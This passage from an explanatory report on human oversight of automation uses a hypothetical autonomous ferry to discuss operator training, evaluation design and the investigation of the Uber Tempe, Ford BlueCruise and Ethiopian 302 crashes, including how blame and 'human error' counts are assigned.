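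Both papers report results on teamwork and scores, not human error. Wu and colleagues also defined good teamwork as frequent use of the agent, which is what they had told the guided players to practise. A ferry operator who relies on the software more often might be relying on it too much. Guided practice is still a reasonable way to start a course, provided it also tells operators when to refuse the software's help.

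The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI. It also suggests perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a task so that the team has to adapt. In human teams, this has sometimes worked better than cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs. On the ferry, only the operator can cross-train, by practising steering, because the software cannot learn what it is like to supervise three ferries.

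The report's concern that machines could not use natural language well enough for team training is now largely out of date. Its other concerns remain, including how training affects trust and when to teach a standard routine instead of adaptation. The ferry company probably needs to teach both for the takeover. Operators should practise the routine until they know it well, then meet cases where the voice names the wrong boat or the colleague has left the desk. These exercises don't require an expensive simulator. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which simpler simulations, if carefully designed, worked as well as realistic ones, or better, for practising coordination.

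### Is the machine a teammate?

In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that people who work together must commit to shared goals, be able to predict each other's actions, accept redirection and keep repairing their common understanding of the situation. Automation that cannot support this leaves all the coordination to the human. On the ferry, the operator would have to guess why the software had stopped, and the software would continue with a plan the operator had already abandoned.

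The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison of computers to teammates. He argues that computers are not people and cannot take responsibility, and that designers who imitate human colleagues miss what computers do better. He prefers powerful tools that people control, with clear displays and records of what happened. If the ferry hits a kayak, calling the software a teammate may suggest that the software shares the blame, although the responsibility belongs to the operator, the company or the designers. The word may also lead an operator to expect the judgement and common sense of a human colleague.

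Research reported by the National Academies gives some support to that last concern. People often wanted AI teammates to be at least as good as human ones, although the systems lacked basic teamwork abilities. This shows that expectations can be too high, but not that the word "teammate" raises them. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *TG of the Month* mentions another comparison, with dog handlers. A handler directs a dog and learns to read its behaviour without expecting it to share responsibility for the plan.

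Klein and colleagues described conditions that machines would have to meet, so their argument does not justify calling any existing software a teammate. Many of those conditions, such as showing intentions and accepting redirection, would also make a better tool. The two positions would still lead to different courses:

| Part of the course | If the software is a teammate | If the software is a tool |
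|---|---|---|
| First lesson | What goals the operator and software share | What the operator controls and is responsible for |
| Wording in exercises | "We are giving way to two boats" | "The software is tracking two boats" |
| Main practice | Predicting the software's next move and giving it the operator's plan | Finding faults, overriding the software and steering by hand |
| Fallback when the operator is silent | Back-up from another team member | A safety device that the company has tested and is responsible for |
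| Debriefing | How well each side anticipated the other | Which decisions by operators, managers or designers led to the result |

The ferry company can combine most of this. Operators need to be able to predict the software so they can notice when it behaves strangely, and they need practice in overriding it. Wording that presents the software as a tool is safer, because "we are giving way to two boats" hides the difference between what the operator sees and what the software has detected. The company could test this choice by giving two groups the same course with different wording, then comparing how often each group accepts wrong advice from the software.

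### How to evaluate a course

An end-of-course questionnaire shows whether operators liked the course. Pollitt and colleagues want evaluations to measure behaviour, operations and longer-term outcomes as well. Failed takeovers are too rare to show an effect quickly, so the ferry company should begin by measuring how operators handle errors planted in a simulator.

The company should assign operators at random to the CRM course or to the same number of hours of ordinary simulator practice. Without that comparison, it could not tell whether an improvement came from the course or from practice alone. Both groups then face new scenarios, including crossings where the software misses a boat or gives wrong advice, where a colleague makes scripted errors, and where the software works perfectly. The assessors who score the recordings should not know which operators took the course.

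The assessors should record several things separately:

- whether the operator detected each planted error, pointed it out and corrected it, and how long each step took
- how often the operator rejected correct advice or took over without need
- how many errors the operator introduced, such as reversing towards a kayak
- whether the operator followed the agreed routine when the software or the colleague was silent

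*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* likewise recommends measuring the error recovery rate and other features of the process, because overall results can hide weaknesses. Assessors should also count unnecessary takeovers, because otherwise a course could appear successful just by making operators suspicious of everything. Ziakkas and colleagues would also assess whether people challenge the machine appropriately, including in scenarios with no clear right answer. Assessors will disagree more about those scenarios, so two should score each recording independently.

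The company needs enough operators as well as enough planted errors. Suppose ten operators take the course and ten do not, and each faces ten planted errors. The trained group misses 20 of its 100 errors and the untrained group misses 40. If every error were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 32 percentage points, which would be clear evidence of a benefit.

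But some operators are better than others, so the company learns less from ten results from one person than from one result from each of ten people. If the correlation between an operator's results is 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The interval then runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the course may have had no effect. Adding operators would narrow this interval much more than adding errors for the same twenty people. A small company could pool its results with those of other ferry companies that use the same course.

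The company should repeat the test after about six months, without telling operators beforehand which skills it will cover, to find out how much they have retained. It should also compare the simulator results with recordings of real takeovers, since operators may use the routine only when they know they are being assessed. If a software update requires a new HEP, the company should also revise the course and test operators again, because they may still be predicting how the old version behaves.

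## Investigating incidents without stopping at the operator

Suppose the ferry hits a kayak even though its operator has taken the course and practised takeovers. The first fact to emerge may be that the operator was looking at a phone, and a company that wants a quick answer will stop there. To get further, investigators should:

1. Secure the machine's records before anyone restarts or updates it.
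2. Reconstruct what the operator could see and do at each moment.
3. Compare the work as people did it with the work as designed.
4. Look for causes in the decisions of managers, designers and regulators.

The records come first because a restart can overwrite them, whereas the minutes of a management meeting will usually still exist next month.

### Records can be missing or misleading

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. Ford's BlueCruise system was controlling the Mach-E's steering and speed. It allowed the Mach-E's driver to take his hands off the wheel but required him to watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia eight days later.

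Investigators had only part of the record. The module that should have stored the forward camera's images and the sensors' detections recorded nothing of the crash, perhaps because it lost power. The data the car sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the impact. US rules require cars to record airbag data but not data about driving automation. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum.

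The module that monitored the driver was working, but it wrongly rated him as attentive for the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Gaze data from the same module show that he was mostly looking at the central screen, probably to follow directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The system gave an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. An investigator therefore needs to know how a machine assigns a label such as "attentive" before using it as evidence.

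The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 miles per hour, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never registered as moving, because false detections could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this, so a driver who had read it carefully could still expect the car to slow down.

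In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Ford's BlueCruise let her drive about 27 miles per hour over the limit through roadworks. The NTSB recommended that regulators require carmakers to record automation data, and that Ford change its driver-monitoring system to add up short distractions over a longer period.

After a collision, the ferry company should save the raw sensor data, the software version and settings, the operator's commands, the voice recordings and a copy of what the screens displayed. It should also check that the clocks agree. If the software's clock runs three seconds ahead of the control desk's, an operator who took five seconds to answer an alert will appear to have taken two.

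### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

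| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
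| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might intend to cross.

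The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

When that second ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

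So the first alert came a fifth of a second before impact. For the operator this was an unrequested takeover, and investigators who timed her response from the alert would have found it very quick.

### What the operator could have seen

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for five of the last six seconds, towards the place where she had put her phone. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

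It was harder to establish what an attentive operator would have seen. In the video from the car's forward camera, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, which suggests hardly anyone could have stopped. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video showed. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

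The NTSB also allowed for a bend in the road, since drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Marc Green disputes a similar conclusion by the Tempe police. He argues that they misunderstood the research on reaction times and wrongly applied data on ordinary drivers to people who supervise self-driving cars. The second objection also weakens the NTSB's estimate, because a supervisor who sees a pedestrian has to decide that the car is not going to brake, which an ordinary driver does not. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers typically needed more than four seconds to resume control, although they faced no emergency and did not have their hands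 ready over the wheel, which Uber required of its operators.

The evidence that the operator was not watching is therefore much stronger than the evidence that watching would have prevented the collision. The claim that she could have reduced the force of the impact is easier to defend, because even a second of hard braking would have lowered the speed a good deal.

### Work as designed and work as done

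Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot ready, record unusual events and intervene in an emergency. The company also banned phones. Investigators who compare these rules with the actual work can learn more than that one person broke a rule.

Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training covered such pedestrians. But the software's designers had not built it to account for them.

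Several company decisions had also left more of the work to the operator:

- **One person instead of two.** Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the car and noted events. Uber removed this person after a new tablet had simplified the notes, which allowed it to run more cars.
- **No independent braking.** Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the rest, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.
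- **Little checking.** Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule.
- **No safety department.** The head of operations also acted as safety manager, and the company had no formal safety plan.

Uber had practical reasons for the first two decisions, but those decisions made almost everything depend on one person staying alert, and the company rarely checked whether that person was. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with someone in the car.

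The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, followed by Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. As after the Nogales crash, the most useful remedies were changes to the system around the person at the controls. Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's braking system active and changed its own software to retain an object's previous locations. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

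### One crash, eight methods

Investigators can organise such findings in many ways, and the method they choose affects which causes they notice. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight of these methods to the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts failures into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and organisational influences. In the Tempe case, Stanton and colleagues classed the operator's alleged streaming as an unsafe act, specifically a routine violation. They counted her competing tasks and the disabled Volvo system among the preconditions. They treated the heavy workload for one person as a supervisory failure, and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme as an organisational influence.

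An AcciMap is a diagram on which the analyst places decisions and events at levels running from equipment up to government, and draws arrows to show how each influenced others. It has no fixed list of failures. The Tempe AcciMap has eight levels, with international influences at the top, and includes 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. One chain of arrows begins with the lack of standards for testing automated cars, which left Uber without guidance on how to run its tests.

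| Method | What it brings out in Tempe | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, a timeline with a row for each actor | Who did what, and when | Management and regulation |
| Fault tree | The combination of events that produced the collision | Events that continue or overlap |
| Bow-tie, with causes on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | Each safeguard that failed | How the causes affected one another |
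| HFACS | Supervision and organisation behind the unsafe act | Government, and anything without a category |
| FRAM, a network of functions that normally vary | 7 of 13 functions did not work as safe operation required | Government and regulators |
| EAST, linked networks of tasks, people and information | Information that the operator or pedestrian lacked or did not use | The main points, if the diagrams become too complex |
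| STAMP-CAST, the accident-analysis relative of STPA | Weak controls at every level | Human and organisational factors that do not fit a control diagram |
| AcciMap | Links between government, company and car | The thinking behind each decision |

Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap. Their comparison favours it somewhat, because they took two of their four sets of criteria from Rasmussen's work on accidents, which AcciMap is based on, and gave many of the ratings themselves. However, they ranked it above EAST, even though Stanton had helped develop a version of EAST. For most of the methods, they found little evidence that two analysts would reach the same result. This is a particular concern with AcciMap, because it lets the analyst choose which actors and causes to include.

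The comparison also shows how much any method depends on its facts. Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary report and news coverage, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but police had found five of the six nearby street lights working. They attributed the lack of braking to the disabled Volvo system. None of their eight analyses includes Uber's one-second delay or the discarded tracking record, which are probably the two most important facts about the software.

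For the ferry, a timeline is the best place to start because it shows where evidence is missing. An AcciMap can then help investigators examine causes above the level of the operator. HFACS becomes more useful when a company has dozens of incidents to compare, since its fixed categories make the incidents easier to count.

### Flight 302 and the effect of hindsight

Some analysts also calculate how likely the errors in an accident were. Jafarli and Al-Douri did this in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* for Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed soon after take-off on 10 March 2019.

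A sensor on the left side had failed and indicated that the nose was pointing far too high. It gave an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the right never exceeded 15.3. Software called MCAS, which relied on the left sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots' training had not covered MCAS. They followed the checklist and cut the electric power to the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS was moving. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel. After they restored the power, MCAS activated a final time and pushed the nose down.

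Jafarli and Al-Douri used Phoenix, the method that traces how a crew takes in information, decides and acts. They took five tasks from the checklist: hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the automatic throttle, cut the power to the stabiliser, and turn the wheel by hand. For these tasks they listed 13 occurrences of seven crew failure modes, some actual and some possible.

| Phase | Occurrences | Example |
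|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | Not responding to the stall warning |
| Decision | 3 | Misjudging why the hand wheel would not turn |
| Action | 9 | Leaving the automatic throttle on |

Jafarli and Al-Douri then used a Bayesian network to adjust a base probability for each failure. High stress and reduced attention raised the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Turning the wheel by hand, a step the crew failed, had the highest failure probability. Holding the column and cutting the power had the lowest, which they call reasonable because the crew succeeded at those steps.

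One success cannot show that the probability of error is low. A crew with a 30% chance of failing at a task will still succeed seven times out of ten, so the outcome on Flight 302 fits an error probability of 0.3 about as well as one of 0.0008. One failure does not show that a high estimate is right, either. To test the estimates, analysts would need to observe many crews facing the same sensor failure in a simulator.

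Hindsight also affects the inputs. After a crash, the analyst knows that the crew were under great stress and sets that factor accordingly, but nobody knew this before the flight. If such stress and reduced attention occurred in one in ten of these emergencies, a forecast made before the flight would have been 0.9 × 0.00029 + 0.1 × 0.0008, or about 0.00034. That figure covers all such emergencies, while 0.0008 covers only those with great stress and reduced attention. An airline that used 0.0008 to plan for all of them would more than double its estimate of the risk. A team can limit this effect by asking someone unaware of the outcome to rate the conditions using only what the crew knew at each point.

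A more basic problem is that all 13 failures in the calculation are crew failures. It omits software that relies on a single sensor, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave machine failure modes to future work. An airline that read only this list would retrain its pilots, but a check that compared the two sensors would have protected every crew, however well trained.

### Who should take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator who absorbs the blame similarly protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

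Tempe fits this pattern. The operator did not choose to work alone, disable the Volvo brakes or delay the emergency response. The NTSB says that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which was her whole job. Yet prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

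But she did control whether to watch television. Uber had trained her and banned phones, she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the distraction was not a momentary lapse after a long, dull drive. The NTSB calls it a typical effect of complacency, which may explain why watching felt safe, but she still chose to start the programme.

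Elish's argument is a good reason to keep investigating after finding an operator's mistake, but it doesn't excuse every operator. Finding that a company was negligent doesn't make its employee less negligent, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. It helps to ask whether another operator with the same training, workload and equipment might well have done the same. If the ferry's operator missed the kayak while answering an alarm from another ferry, the answer is probably yes, and the company should look at its staffing. If the operator was watching a film, the company has a disciplinary case, but it should still find out why nobody noticed and how common this is.

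It helps to keep the safety investigation separate from any inquiry into blame. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A ferry company could let its safety investigators work separately from its managers and lawyers. Operators who expect to be punished for describing a slip honestly will stop doing so, and investigators often cannot tell from the logs alone what the operators intended.

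### Putting the findings back into the analysis

The company should use an investigation's findings to revise the list of errors it drew up before the ferry sailed. Those findings may come from someone else's accident, as in these examples.

| Finding | New entry for the ferry | Effect on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software lost an object's history when its label changed | Software loses a boat's track after relabelling it | Measure separately how often operators miss such boats |
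| Uber's software delayed braking without an alert | Software holds back a manoeuvre and does not tell the operator | Subtract the delay from the time available for a takeover |
| Ford's monitor restarted its count after a brief glance | Attention monitor rates a distracted operator as attentive | Give the monitor no credit until trials include repeated short glances |
| Uber removed the second person | Nobody at the next desk can catch a missed boat | Recalculate without the colleague |

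The company should be slower to change an error probability after a single accident, because an accident adds a failure without showing how many opportunities there were. Suppose the current estimate comes from 4 failures in 100 takeovers, all with the present software and staffing. In the following year, 40 takeovers succeed and one fails. An analyst who adds only the failure gets 5/101, or about 0.050. Counting all 41 takeovers gives 5/141, or about 0.035, which is lower than the 0.04 estimated before the accident. Late takeovers that ended harmlessly should also count as failures, since a collision may have been avoided only because another boat happened to turn away.

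### Why counts of "human error" mislead

In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe investigation, the NTSB linked the "large majority" of the 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. The Tempe crash shows how much that category depends on what a database records. A database that recorded only the probable cause would list the crash as an operator's error. One that recorded only the first thing to go wrong in the final seconds would list it as a software failure, and a database of management failures could include it too.

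Records of less serious incidents have the same weakness. Before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Someone who only counted incidents would probably blame the other drivers for nearly all of these, but the count would not show whether the test cars had sometimes braked in a way that a driver behind would not expect.

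Many databases are also incomplete. The NTSB concluded that the US regulator's data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete, because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways and report different numbers. A carmaker that receives automatic crash messages may appear to have more crashes than one that relies on forum posts.

The largest omission from incident databases is the accidents that people prevent. Suppose a fleet of ferries has ten collisions in ten years, and investigators attribute eight to operators and two to the software. During the same period, operators take over in time to prevent 50 collisions that the software would have caused. Human error accounts for 80% of the collisions in the database, but removing the operators would have avoided eight collisions and led to 50 more.
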